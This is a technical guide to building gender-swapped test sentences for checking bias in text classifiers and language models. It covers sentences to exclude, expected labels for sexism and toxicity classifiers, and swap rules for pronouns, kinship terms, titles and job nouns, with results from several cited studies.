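Some sentences have no sensible swapped copy, whatever their source. They are mainly about sex-linked medical facts, named historical people or plots that depend on one gender.

| Reason to leave out | Original | Subject-only swap | Full swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-linked medical fact | Mrs Lee gave birth while her husband parked the car. | Mr Lee gave birth while his husband parked the car. | Mr Lee gave birth while his wife parked the car. |
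| Named historical person | Marie Curie shared a Nobel Prize with her husband. | Marie Curie shared a Nobel Prize with his husband. | Marie Curie shared a Nobel Prize with his wife. |
| Plot that depends on gender | She enlisted disguised as a man because the army refused women. | He enlisted disguised as a man because the army refused women. | He enlisted disguised as a woman because the army refused men. |

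A sentence can work under one swap and fail under the other. The subject-only copy of the army sentence makes no sense, while the full swap is coherent but describes a very unusual army. For "Mr Shah drove his pregnant wife to hospital", the subject-only copy, "Ms Shah drove her pregnant wife to hospital", is plausible, but the full swap gives her a pregnant husband. A tester should therefore check that each sentence makes sense under the swap being used. A test that compares the two swaps should include only sentences that make sense under both, so that both results come from the same sentences.

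The excluded sentences can be useful in a separate test. DiFair, a collection that Veloso and Schütze used, includes both sentences with historical or biological clues to gender and sentences without clues. A model should use gender when a sentence has these clues and otherwise show no preference.

### The expected label

The expected label is the one the swapped sentence should receive. For sentiment, it is usually the original label, because "She adored the film" and "He adored the film" are equally positive. The same is true of occupation, since someone who "teaches chemistry at a secondary school" is a teacher whether the sentence begins with *she* or *he*.

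When the expected label stays the same, a tester can state the requirement precisely. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for a sentence x, and let ε be the largest difference the tester will tolerate. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* calls a classifier counterfactually fair if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every sentence x and every permitted copy x′

The result depends on which swapped copies the tester permits. Suppose ε is 0.03 and every complaint involves one woman and one man. The classifier from the previous section that adds 0.05 for each woman meets the condition under full swaps, which leave the number of women unchanged, but fails it under subject-only swaps, which change that number by one.

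For sexism, misogyny or hate speech, the correct label may change when the gender is swapped. Counter-GAP's rule of discarding groups with different labels would then remove the sentences in which gender matters. The tester has to decide on a label for each swapped copy, and the question to ask depends on the swap.

| Version | Sentence | What the annotator has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Women should obey their husbands. | Is it sexist to demand that wives obey their husbands? |
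| Subject-only swap | Men should obey their husbands. | Is this about inequality between women and men at all? |
| Full swap | Men should obey their wives. | Is it equally sexist to demand that husbands obey their wives? |

In the subject-only copy, both partners are husbands. Read literally, the sentence means that each must obey the other, so it no longer places one gender above the other. An annotator might take it as a joke, a mistake or a hostile remark about same-sex couples. A sexism classifier that flags the original but not this copy may well be right.

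The full swap keeps the demand for obedience and reverses who has to obey. One annotator may call the swapped sentence sexist because it assigns people a lower position based on their gender. Another may disagree because they define sexism in terms of women's historical subordination. The tester needs a written definition of sexism before anyone labels the copies.

*BeyondGender* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) labels about 21,000 English and Chinese comments separately for sexism, the gender targeted, misogyny and misandry (hatred of, contempt for or prejudice against men). Its rules count a comment as sexist if it conveys prejudice or discrimination based on gender, and one example tells a man to do all the heavy lifting because he is a man. By that standard, swapping "Women should obey their husbands" to "Men should obey their wives" leaves the sentence sexist but changes its target from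 women to men. The original is probably misogynistic and the copy probably isn't, since the rules mention controlling women. The expected label therefore stays the same for a sexism classifier but probably changes for a misogyny classifier.

The copy is not necessarily misandrist. Under these rules, a sexist comment is misogynistic or misandrist only if it blatantly conveys hatred, contempt or prejudice. The target's gender does not determine the label either. In the English test set, 47% of the sexist comments about men counted as misogynistic, partly because the rules include contempt for men who seem feminine. A tester therefore cannot produce the new labels by exchanging *misogyny* and *misandry*. Annotators should label the copies, preferably without seeing the originals, so that they judge each sentence on its own. With clear rules, they can be consistent. Luo and colleagues' annotators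 agreed about sexism on 280 of 300 sampled comments.

### Asymmetric pairs in toxicity detection

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* addresses the same problem in toxicity classification. "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", so this pair is asymmetric, and the researchers argue that testers should require equal scores only for symmetric pairs. Requiring equal scores for every pair could harm the more vulnerable group, because the classifier would have to ignore the word that makes a comment an attack.

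Deciding by hand which pairs should share a label is slow, so one group of researchers used a rule of thumb and analysed harmless and toxic comments separately. If a comment is harmless, most swapped versions of it will be harmless too. A toxic comment may be toxic because of the group it names, so a different label for the copy may be correct. The rule is imperfect, as their example of "black power" shows.

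To measure the effect of ignoring these distinctions, they also trained classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, in some cases adding a penalty for scoring a comment and its swapped copies differently. The swaps covered identity terms in general, not only gendered ones. With the strongest penalty, the average difference in score on harmless comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002, while overall performance hardly changed. But among test comments with identity terms, that classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had caught. One of the researchers judged 27 of these to have an asymmetric copy. Conversely, the penalised classifier was right and the ordinary one wrong in 20 cases, none of them asymmetric. Asymmetry therefore explains about a third of the newly missed comments.

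Applying the penalty only to harmless comments did not solve the problem. The average difference on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the classifier had learned nearly identical representations of the different groups.

### When gendered words become evidence of sexism

A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and treat gendered words as evidence of sexism wherever they occur. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) found in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* that a training method meant to make classifiers more robust can lead to this mistake. In this method, people edit a sexist post as little as possible until it is no longer sexist, and the edited copy goes into the training data with the opposite label. Lu and colleagues instead keep the original label on the gender-swapped copy.

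Some of the edits change gendered words, and others make more general changes, such as adding a negation. When removing a gendered word turns a sexist post into a harmless one, the classifier can learn that the word itself makes a post sexist.

Sen and colleagues trained one set of classifiers only on original posts and another on a mix of half sexist originals, a quarter harmless originals and a quarter edited harmless copies. They tested both sets of classifiers on two collections of posts containing gendered words. One collection came from a separate dataset of sexist and harmless posts, and the other came from HateCheck, a set of difficult test cases for hate-speech classifiers. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that a classifier labelled sexist.

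| Classifier | Test posts | Trained on originals only | Trained with edited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Separate dataset | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| BERT | HateCheck, cases about women | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Logistic regression | Separate dataset | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Logistic regression | HateCheck, cases about women | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The classifiers trained with edited copies also missed fewer sexist posts, with BERT's miss rate on the separate dataset falling from 0.64 to 0.33. Part of the rise in false positives may therefore reflect a general shift towards the label "sexist" rather than a response to gendered words. Comparing types of edit gives more direct evidence of such a response. On HateCheck, BERT classifiers trained on edits to gendered words had the highest false-positive rates. But edited copies did not always raise false positives, and for hate speech in general they lowered BERT's rate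 on HateCheck from 0.24 to 0.08.

A gender-swapped test of a sexism classifier should contain many harmless sentences about women, including ones where a person reports or objects to sexism. If "The woman asked for a receipt" gets the label "sexist" and its male copy does not, the difference is an error under any definition of sexism.

### Should a classifier ever use gender?

Xie and colleagues say a gender-neutral model should base its predictions on the rest of the meaning, not on gender. Sobhani and Delany say an ideal system should perform equally well whatever gender a text mentions. A misogyny classifier that correctly gives different labels to "Women should obey their husbands" and "Men should obey their wives" fails Xie and colleagues' requirement because it uses gender, but it can still perform equally well on texts about women and texts about men.

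The opposing position is that gender is sometimes part of the evidence. The argument about asymmetric pairs supports this for toxicity. Veloso and Schütze support it for language itself, since a model has to know that *she* normally follows *the woman*. They call this factual gender and distinguish it from stereotypes, such as expecting *she* after *the nurse*. When they disabled the neurons most involved in stereotyped predictions in two language models, the models also became much worse at predicting factual gender.

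People disagree about whether a gender-swapped clinical record should always keep its original label. A broken wrist is equally urgent in a woman and a man, so a triage classifier should give both records the same score. But sudden lower abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman could be an ectopic pregnancy, which is an emergency that a man cannot have, so a higher urgency score for the woman may be correct. Someone who wants classifiers to ignore gender can reply that doctors also hold mistaken beliefs about how women and men experience illness, and that a classifier trained on their decisions may learn these beliefs along with the real differences.

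*EQUITRIAGE* removes records about pregnancy or the prostate, but this doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the abdominal-pain record mentions neither. Clinicians need to set an expected label for each version, ideally before they see the classifier's output. Medical exam questions like those that Yang and colleagues swapped also need an expected answer for each version, because a changed answer is an error only if the correct answer stayed the same.

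## Rules for pronouns

English third-person pronouns change form with their role in the sentence. The table gives the forms of *he*, *she* and singular *they*. The forms in bold, *her* and *his*, each fill two roles.

| Role | Example | he | she | singular they |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | ___ slept. | he | she | they |
| Object | Lee saw ___. | him | **her** | them |
| Possessive before a noun | This is ___ coat. | **his** | **her** | their |
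| Possessive standing alone | The coat is ___. | **his** | hers | theirs |
| Reflexive | The actor hurt ___. | himself | herself | themself or themselves |

Most gendered pronouns have a single counterpart. *He* and *she* replace each other, as do *himself* and *herself*, while *him* always becomes *her* and *hers* always becomes *his*. But *her* may become *him* or *his*, and *his* may become *her* or *hers*, depending on its grammatical role. A swap list cannot choose between these options because it matches only spelling. If it always changes *her* to *his*, "Her teacher was proud of her" becomes "His teacher was proud of his". If it always uses *him*, the result is "Him teacher was proud of him". The correct swap is "His teacher was proud of him."

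The irregular forms also matter for classifiers that add up a weight for each word. The female sentence contains *her* twice, while the male one contains *his* and *him* once each, so the signed difference is twice the weight of *her*, minus the weights of *his* and *him*.

### Choosing the right form

One solution is to use part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical category. Lu and colleagues do this in their "grammatical intervention", using tags that came with their training data. *Her* becomes *his* if the tag marks a possessive and *him* if it marks an object. In "Her teacher was proud of her", the first *her* is possessive and the second is an object, so the result is "His teacher was proud of him."

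Lu and colleagues give no rule for turning *his* into *hers*. A tester can add one that replaces *his* with *her* when it modifies a noun and with *hers* otherwise. "His teacher was proud of him" then becomes "Her teacher was proud of her", and "The coat is his" becomes "The coat is hers".

Most texts come without part-of-speech tags, so the tester has to run a tagger, and taggers make mistakes. *Detecting Independent Pronoun Bias with Partially-Synthetic Data Generation* (Monarch and Morrison, 2020) reported that the major taggers and parsers had failed for 20 years to recognise *hers* and *theirs* as pronouns, labelling them as nouns or adjectives. The same programs recognised *his* as a pronoun when it stood alone, because the same spelling often appeared before a noun in their training data. A program that swaps only words tagged as pronouns would leave some instances of *hers* unchanged.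 Since *hers* has only one role, the program can match it by spelling and ignore the tag.

Rachel Draelos, who wrote *Matriarchy Classics*, uses a language model to choose the form but does not let it edit the sentence. For "Her teacher was proud of her", the steps are:

1. A rule replaces each *her* with both options, giving "Him/his teacher was proud of him/his".
2. The language model lists only the correct pronouns, in order: "his, him".
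3. A rule inserts them into the sentence and restores the capital.
4. Another rule checks that each pronoun is one of the two allowed forms, and records any failure for a person to review.

The model cannot change any other word, whereas models that edited whole sentences often made unpredictable errors. However, the final check does not detect when an allowed form is the wrong one. In *The Great Gatsby*, Daisy puts her arm through a man's, and the program produced "put his arm through her" instead of "through hers". Draelos corrected this by hand.

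A language model can also score complete sentences. *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to replace *he* and *she* with singular *they*. The program writes out every possible version and keeps the one with the highest probability under the language model GPT-2. A swap of "Her teacher was proud of her" would produce four versions to score. The program made more mistakes on female sentences than on male ones, partly because of GPT-2's errors on *her*. Such uneven errors harm a gender test because they put more faulty copies on one side of the comparison.

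In a few sentences, "her" could become either "him" or "his", and the right choice is clear only from the surrounding text. "I saw her duck" becomes "I saw him duck" if she lowered her head and "I saw his duck" if she owns a bird.

### Assigning each pronoun to a person

For a subject-only swap, the tester must also decide who each pronoun refers to. In "Her teacher was proud of her", both pronouns probably refer to the same pupil. If the pupil is the person under test, the copy is "His teacher was proud of him." But if an earlier sentence shows that the second *her* refers to the pupil's sister, the copy is "His teacher was proud of her." If the teacher is the person under test, neither pronoun changes and the sentence has no subject-only copy.

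*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) includes subject-only and one-gender versions of 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia plot summaries. In the subject-only set, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt". The all-male version also changes the aunt to an uncle. The written rule for the subject-only set is to replace only the grammatical subject, but the example also changes *her*, which refers to the same person. A clearer rule would specify the person and cover every pronoun that refers to them. The researchers first tried using GPT-4 for the labelling, but its results were inconsistent, particularly for the subject-only set, so four people labelled the sentences by hand.

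Some pronouns have no clear referent. *AmbiCoref* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) gives the example "The mother told the sister that she bored the client." Like "Mrs Clark told her sister that she had won", this sentence has two possible subject-only copies, and the right one depends on whether "she" is the mother or the sister.

Yuan and colleagues tested five coreference systems on such sentences and on clearer versions with a different verb, such as *saw* for *bored*. Human readers became less confident when the pronoun was ambiguous. Four of the five systems hardly changed their output and mostly linked the ambiguous pronoun to the first person mentioned. A swapping program that relied on one of these systems would usually treat the mother as the one who bored the client, without flagging the ambiguity.

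*Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on sentences from the same collection. The models could flag ambiguous pronouns, but they could not do this and also resolve the clear ones reliably.

| Reader | Clear pronouns resolved correctly | Ambiguous pronouns detected |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1, given only the question | 90.3% | 3.7% |
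| GPT-4o, given only the question | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, told it may answer "Ambiguous" | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| o3, told it may answer "Ambiguous" | 41.6% | 73.2% |

A model that flags too many sentences as ambiguous is more useful for making pairs than one that flags too few. A person can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, but a missed ambiguity may put a faulty pair in the test.

Shore and colleagues also found a gender gap. Given the same instructions as the human readers, GPT-4o was right on 52.3% of the clear sentences about men and 34.9% of those about women, compared with 52.9% and 49.1% for people. These percentages count "probably" answers as wrong, so part of the gap may reflect the model's stated confidence. Still, a tester who assigns pronouns automatically should check samples of male and female originals separately.

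If the surrounding text doesn't show whom a pronoun refers to, the tester should discard the sentence from a subject-only test. If the referent is known but the sentence is unclear on its own, the tester can replace the pronoun with a noun. For example, if "she" means the sister in "The mother told the sister that she bored the client," the pair becomes "The mother told the sister that the sister bored the client" and "The father told the sister that the sister bored the client." Both sentences must use the noun, and the classifier must score the reworded original, or the comparison would include the effect of repeating the noun. In a full swap, the tester can keep the pronoun and change "she" to "he" because both people change gender.

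Repeating the noun doesn't work in a coreference test, because it removes the pronoun being tested. *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the Winogender schemas, replaces ambiguous templates with reworked ones. Possessives were one difficulty. If a doctor and a patient discuss "her diagnosis", the phrase could mean the diagnosis the doctor made or the one the patient received. An independent annotator judged that 98.2% of the final templates had a unique, correct referent.

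### Replacing the words

The program should make all the replacements in a single pass and match only whole words, or *the* will become *tshe*.

*He's*, *he'd* and *he'll* become *she's*, *she'd* and *she'll*, whatever the shortened verb is. How to swap them depends on how the program divides the text into words. If it keeps contractions whole, as Draelos's program does, the swap list needs an entry for each one. The widely used toolkit NLTK splits them at the apostrophe, so the pieces must be rejoined exactly, because a stray space in only the copy is an extra difference between the sentences.

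The copy should also keep the original's capitals. The complaint "HE lied to me" should become "SHE lied to me", since the emphasis may affect the output of a classifier of angry messages. Some pronouns are merged into other words, so a program that searches for separate pronouns will miss them. A character in *The Great Gatsby* says "stopus car" for "stop his car", and Draelos changed this by hand to "stopper car".

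### Animals, ships, God and generic *he*

Writers also use *he* and *she* for things other than people. In *The Great Gatsby*, the narrator's dog is *him*. Draelos, who aims to invert all the gendered language in a novel, changes this to *her*. A tester who wants to measure the effect of people's gender should keep the dog's pronoun, because changing it adds an unrelated difference. If the tester does change an animal's pronoun, any gendered noun for the animal must change too, so *the bull lowered his head* becomes *the cow lowered her head*.

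Calling a ship *she* is a convention unrelated to any person's gender. A classifier may score "He's a fast ship" differently because it is odd English. *He* is the traditional English pronoun for God, and changing "God in His mercy" to "God in Her mercy" adds a religious claim. The tester should leave these pronouns unchanged under both swaps or omit the sentences.

A full swap that follows this rule also needs some coreference information, since the program has to detect when *she* refers to a ship. Lu and colleagues' grammatical intervention does not change gendered words that refer to the same thing as a proper noun, which should preserve the pronouns for God and for named ships. However, it also preserves the pronouns of every person named in the text.

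Generic *he* refers to anyone of a certain kind, as in "A driver must carry his licence." Many readers will take this as a rule for all drivers, but "A driver must carry her licence" may suggest a particular woman or a rule for women. The swap then changes who the sentence covers as well as its gender. Sentences with generic *he* are best left out, or analysed separately from those about particular people.

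### Quoted speech and first-person narrators

The same pronoun can refer to different people inside and outside quotation marks. In "Mrs Clark said that she was ready", *she* is probably Mrs Clark, so the subject-only copy is "Mr Clark said that he was ready." In "'She is ready,' said Mrs Clark", *she* is someone else, because Mrs Clark would call herself *I*. The subject-only copy is "'She is ready,' said Mr Clark", and the full swap is "'He is ready,' said Mr Clark."

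Changing the pronouns in a quotation from a real person misreports what that person said. This may change the expected label for a classifier that detects false news, so testers should leave such quotations out.

The first-person pronouns *I*, *me* and *my* are not gendered. When the narrator of *The Great Gatsby* describes his dog and the Finnish woman who cooked his breakfast, the full swap changes the words for the dog and the woman but none for the narrator, so a subject-only swap of the narrator would give an identical sentence. Identical pairs don't show whether the classifier relies on gendered words, and they pull the average difference towards zero because their own expected difference is zero. A first-person text therefore belongs in a subject-only test only if something else marks the writer's gender, such as the "28m" in the forum post that Sharma and colleagues quote.

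### Singular *they*

Some testers add a third version of each sentence with singular *they*. In this version, *her* becomes *their* or *them*, and *his* becomes *their* or *theirs*. *He's* becomes *they're* if it stands for *he is* and *they've* if it stands for *he has*.

Replacing *he* or *she* with *they* can change the verb, unlike a swap between *he* and *she*. "She touches" becomes "they touch", and "he was" becomes "they were". The program must find every verb whose subject is the pronoun and leave other verbs unchanged. Sun and colleagues use a parser for this, but it can miss a verb that is far from its subject. Their program turned "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark" into "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark." *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021) describes a program that corrects the verbs with a grammar checker, restricted to grammatical mistakes so that it doesn't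 add commas or replace other words.

Such programs can be accurate on simple sentences. Sun and colleagues compared their program's output with 500 sentences that people had rewritten, excluding sentences about more than one person to avoid ambiguity. The word error rate, which measures how many word changes are needed to reach the correct version, was 0.63%, compared with 12.40% for the unedited sentences. A neural network trained on the program's output had a rate of 0.99%.

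A sentence with *they* may need a different verb form from the same sentence with *he* or *she*, and this change may contribute to any difference in score. Gautam and colleagues avoid this problem in their templates by using past-tense verbs other than *was* and *were*. For example, "She left early", "He left early" and "They left early" differ only in the pronoun. Gautam and colleagues also found that 17% of the Winogender templates had to be modified to work with singular *they*.

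The choice of reflexive pronoun can also affect how software processes a sentence. *NeuTral Rewriter* notes that the American Psychological Association's style guide prefers *themselves* to *themself*. Monarch and Morrison found that some parsers did not recognise *themself*, and that BERT split it into fragments, although its vocabulary contained the other reflexive pronouns as whole words.

*They* can also make it unclear how many people a sentence is about. If an advisor and a student meet to discuss "their future" instead of "her future", the future may belong to both of them. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people and language models to sort 174 uses of *they* on Reddit into plural, generic singular (as in "any expert worth their salt") and singular for a specific person. The human annotators' majority vote was correct for 86.2% of the uses, and the best model, Kimi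 K3, for 94.5%. Some mistakes may have been between the two singular uses, which matters less for a swap. Hartmann also removed completely ambiguous uses, so the result does not show whether the newer models would notice them.

### Differences between subject, object and possessive forms

A test that treats all forms of a pronoun as equivalent can give misleading results. Gautam and colleagues found this problem in Winogender, whose templates were very unevenly divided between grammatical roles.

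| Role of the pronoun | Winogender templates | WinoPron templates |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (*he*, *she*, *they*) | 89 | 120 |
| Object (*him*, *her*, *them*) | 4 | 120 |
| Possessive before a noun (*his*, *her*, *their*) | 27 | 120 |

Winogender has only four templates for objects, so it could show little about how systems handle *him* or *her* as objects. WinoPron has 120 templates for each grammatical role and also corrects typographical errors and mismatched wording between paired templates. It adds the newer pronoun *xe*, bringing the total to 1,440 sentences.

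The nine models that Gautam and colleagues tested scored on average about 10 F1 points lower on WinoPron than on Winogender. This drop reflects all the changes together. Every model did worst on object pronouns. The language model FLAN-T5-xl was 94.3% accurate on subjects, 89.3% on possessives and 81.9% on objects. The researchers suggest that frequency explains part of the gap, since *him* appears about half as often as *he* or *his* in large collections of training text.

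The models' gender associations also varied with the pronoun's grammatical role. Gautam and colleagues recorded the occupations that a model linked to a pronoun too often or too rarely. In both sizes of SpanBERT, no occupation was affected for both *she* and object *her*. The smaller SpanBERT linked managers to *them* too often but to *their* too rarely. WinoPron has only one set of templates for each occupation, so some of these differences may come from the particular sentences. To check a classifier for the same variation, a tester can use several sentences for each grammatical role and report the results for each role separately.

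## Rules for kinship terms, titles, job nouns and names

Besides pronouns, the main gendered words in English are kinship terms, titles, some job nouns and first names. A swap list can handle many of them with one entry each, such as *brother* and *sister*. Others have several counterparts, none, or one with a different meaning.

An entry is safe both ways if each word is the other's only counterpart and the two differ only in gender. A program can check the first condition. If L(w) is the list's replacement for a word w, applying the list twice should restore the word:

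L(L(w)) = w

A program can check that swapping a word twice returns the original word. *Brother* passes because it becomes *sister*, which becomes *brother* again. *Miss* fails if the list turns *Miss* into *Mr* and *Mr* into *Ms*. A person has to judge whether the paired words are equivalent, because pairs that are not, such as *bachelor* and *spinster*, can still pass the program's check.

### Kinship terms

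The basic pairs are *mother* and *father*, *sister* and *brother*, *daughter* and *son*, *wife* and *husband*, *aunt* and *uncle*, and *niece* and *nephew*. A kinship term, like *husband* in the Mrs Clark sentence, marks the gender of the person it refers to, not the gender of the relative mentioned with it. A swap that changes only the subject's gender therefore changes a kinship term only when the term refers to the subject.

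| Original | Whom the kinship term denotes | Subject-only swap | Full swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| She phoned her husband. | Someone else | He phoned his husband. | He phoned his wife. |
| She is a mother. | The subject | He is a father. | He is a father. |
| Anna is Tom's wife. | The subject | Adam is Tom's husband. | Adam is Tina's husband. |

The same rule applies when the writer is the subject. The subject-only copy of "As a mother, I found the film upsetting" is "As a father, I found the film upsetting." "My husband found the film upsetting" has no subject-only copy, because *husband* refers to someone other than the writer.

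Some sentences name both members of a pair, as in "Sam's mother and father waved". If the mother is the subject, the subject-only copy would be "Sam's father and father waved", which sounds unnatural. The full swap, "Sam's father and mother waved", sounds natural.

In-laws and step-relations follow the basic pairs, but their plurals and spellings are easy to overlook. The plural of *mother-in-law* is *mothers-in-law*, and writers use both *stepmother* and *step-mother*. Lu and colleagues' published list has *sons-in-law* but not *mothers-in-law*, and *stepsons* but not *stepbrothers*. Swapping in-law terms can also change what readers assume about a third person. The spouse of "her daughter-in-law" could be her son or her daughter, but many readers will imagine a son. In the swapped copy, "his son-in-law", many will imagine a daughter.

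A few other kinship terms need individual attention:

- *Fiancé* and *fiancée* are a safe pair, but the list needs the spellings with and without accents. Lu and colleagues give only *fiance* and *fiancee*.
- *Widow* and *widower* have matching meanings. *Widow* is the more common word, though, so a classifier may respond to the rarity of *widower*.
- *Dad* has two counterparts, *mum* and *mom*, and the tester should pick the one that fits the text's spelling. Lu and colleagues pair *dad* with the American *mom* but *daddy* with the British *mummy*, so *mum* and *mommy* would stay unchanged.
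- *Cousin*, *spouse*, *sibling* and *parent* don't mark gender and stay as they are under both swaps.

A tester who adds a version with singular *they* will need neutral terms, but some pairs have none. *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022), a study of how to identify gendered nouns with online dictionaries, includes a table of nouns that lists *grandparent* as the neutral term for *grandmother* and *grandfather* but lists none for *widow* and *widower*.

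Kinship words don't always refer to relatives, as in *sister company* and *mother tongue*. The swapping program in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* skips fixed phrases such as "Black Friday" when it exchanges racial terms, and a tester can exempt *mother tongue* in the same way. *Father* in "Father Brown" is a priest's title, so changing the name to "Mother Brown" would mean it no longer refers to a Catholic priest.

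### Titles

*Mr* has three common feminine counterparts. *Mrs* usually indicates that a woman is married and *Miss* that she is not, while *Ms*, like *Mr*, does not indicate marital status. The word lists in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026), made for counting gendered words in models' output, also have more feminine titles and forms of address (seven) than masculine ones (five).

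Testers differ on how to swap *Mr*. Lu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues change it to *Mrs*, while *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* pairs it with *Ms*. Draelos uses both in *Matriarchy Classics*, where the married Mr Bennet of *Pride and Prejudice* becomes Mrs Bennet and the unmarried Mr Darcy becomes Ms Daphne.

Turning *Miss Clark* into *Mr Clark* removes the information that she is unmarried, and swapping back cannot restore it. Marital information can affect a test even if the swap only goes one way. Suppose a classifier predicts whether loan applicants will repay and gives married people higher scores. Comparing "Mr Clark" with "Mrs Clark" would then mix the effect of marriage with that of gender. *Ms* avoids this, so it is the better default.

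If the original has *Miss* or *Mrs*, the tester can change it to *Ms* and compare that version's score with the *Mr* version's. Scoring the *Miss*, *Mrs* and *Ms* versions of the same sentence shows how much the choice of title affects the result. *Mrs* is harmless when it is already clear from the text that the person is married.

*ProText* (2026), a dataset for studying misgendering in longer texts, treats *Dr*, *Prof*, *Rev* and *Mx* as neutral. A swap leaves these titles unchanged, so other words must show the person's gender.

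*Sir* becomes *madam* when it is a polite form of address and *Dame* when it is a British knight's title, so "Sir John Hill" might become "Dame Joan Hill". Sir John's wife is Lady Hill, but a dame's husband gets no title from her, so a full swap turns "Sir John and Lady Hill" into "Dame Joan and Mr Hill".

*Lady* is the counterpart of both *lord* and *gentleman*. Lu and colleagues pair *lady* with *gentleman* but *ladies* with *lords*. Their list has no entry for *gentlemen*, so applying it literally would turn "ladies and gentlemen" into "lords and gentlemen". A tester can avoid such mismatches by entering the singular and plural together, as *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (2019) does in a table that pairs *lord* with *lady* and *lords* with *ladies*.

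*King* and *queen*, *prince* and *princess*, and *duke* and *duchess* can be swapped in either direction when they are ordinary nouns. When one comes before a name, the title, name and pronouns must all change, so a fictional Queen Anna can become King Adam. Sentences about real monarchs and other historical people are best left out.

### Case-sensitive and one-way entries

Some titles are spelled the same as ordinary words. Draelos swaps *Count* and *Miss* only when they begin with a capital, because otherwise "I count the apples" would become "I countess the apples" and "I miss you terribly" would become "I mister you terribly".

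The rule works less well at the start of a sentence. "Miss one payment and they charge you" would become "Mister one payment and they charge you". A stricter rule changes *Miss* only before a capitalised name, but it leaves "Excuse me, Miss" unchanged. For a test set of a few hundred sentences, a person can check every instance. Draelos's list gives *Mister* as the replacement, but *Mr* is the usual spelling before a surname.

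Other entries should work in only one direction. Draelos changes *mayoress* to *mayor* but leaves *mayor* alone when the mayor becomes a woman, because modern readers would find *mayoress* stranger. Such an entry fails the check L(L(w)) = w, since *mayoress* becomes *mayor* and a second swap leaves it as *mayor*. This is a problem if the tester expects a second swap to restore the text, but not if the test makes each copy directly from its original.

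Plurals and possessives need their own entries. An early version of Draelos's program formed them by adding *s* and apostrophes, which produced words such as *mans*. The final version lists every form separately and has more than 930 entries.

### Job nouns

Most job nouns don't belong on a swap list because they don't mark a person's gender. *Nurse* and *pilot*, for example, only have stereotypes attached. Veloso and Schütze distinguish such stereotypes from factual gender. A simple test is to put *male* or *female* in front of the noun. "Male waitress" is a contradiction, so *waitress* marks gender, but "male nurse" makes sense.

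Many feminine job nouns have a masculine counterpart, such as *actor*, *manager* or *poet*, that now covers everyone. A two-way entry for such a pair gives absurd results when the masculine noun refers to a woman. Lu and colleagues pair *manager* with *manageress*, so their list would turn "She is a manager" into "He is a manageress". In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) also object that the pair preserves a male reading of a word that has become neutral.

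The list has nevertheless stayed in use. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked with Lu, used an almost identical list that still includes *manager* and *manageress*.

Making these entries one-way solves the problem. *NeuTral Rewriter* has a set of one-way entries for gender-neutral writing, which change *actress* to *actor*, *comedienne* to *comedian*, *poetess* to *poet* and *usherette* to *usher*. With one-way entries, "The actress forgot her lines" becomes "The actor forgot his lines", and "The actor forgot his lines" becomes "The actor forgot her lines". The second pair differs in one gendered word instead of two, so the pairs are not equally strong tests.

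For words ending in *-man*, the feminine form may be much rarer than the masculine one, as *firewoman* is rarer than *fireman*. *Do Language Models Practice What They Preach?* (2024) lists masculine, feminine and neutral forms for 52 roles, including *fireman*, *firewoman* and *firefighter*. Using the neutral form in both versions avoids the rare word, as in "The firefighter lost his helmet" and "The firefighter lost her helmet". But it also removes a gendered word from the test, and if the sentence has no other gendered word, the two versions become identical.

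Some neutral forms change more than gender. *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024), which replaces gendered words in training text, changes *crewman* to *crew member* and *hitman* to *assassin*. *Assassin* sounds grander than *hitman*, but this doesn't affect the comparison as long as both versions of the sentence use *assassin*.

The tester should check how the original text uses *chairman* and *chairwoman* before treating them as a pair. Some writers call a woman *chairman*, and a two-way entry in the swap list would turn "The chairman said she would resign" into "The chairwoman said he would resign".

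### Pairs with unequal meanings

*Bachelor* and *spinster* both mean an unmarried person, but *spinster* is disparaging, so a sentiment classifier may be correct to score "She is a spinster" lower than "He is a bachelor". "She is unmarried" and "He is unmarried" make a better pair.

*Master* and *mistress* match when they mean the head of a household. But "He has a mistress" usually means he is having an affair, while "She has a master" does not. Lu and colleagues also pair *governor* with *matron* and *milkman* with *milkmaid*. These pairs would turn "Governor Smith signed the bill" into "Matron Smith signed the bill", and a man who delivers milk into a woman who milks cows. Draelos's list replaces *chambermaid* with *manservant* and *nymph* with *satyr*, and she describes both replacements as imperfect. They may be acceptable to a reader of a novel, but in a test they add a difference in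 meaning besides gender.

Gendered insults cause the same problem for toxicity classifiers. Draelos changes the stock insult "Son-of-a-bitch" in *The Great Gatsby* to "Daughter-of-a-bastard", an invented phrase that is probably rare in a classifier's training data. Testers should leave such phrases out or have people label each version.

### Words that contain "man"

A program that replaces the letters *man* wherever they occur will turn *manor* into *womanor*, as Draelos found, and *woman* into *wowoman*. Matching only whole words prevents this, but then the word list must include every gendered compound, such as *salesman* or *policewoman*.

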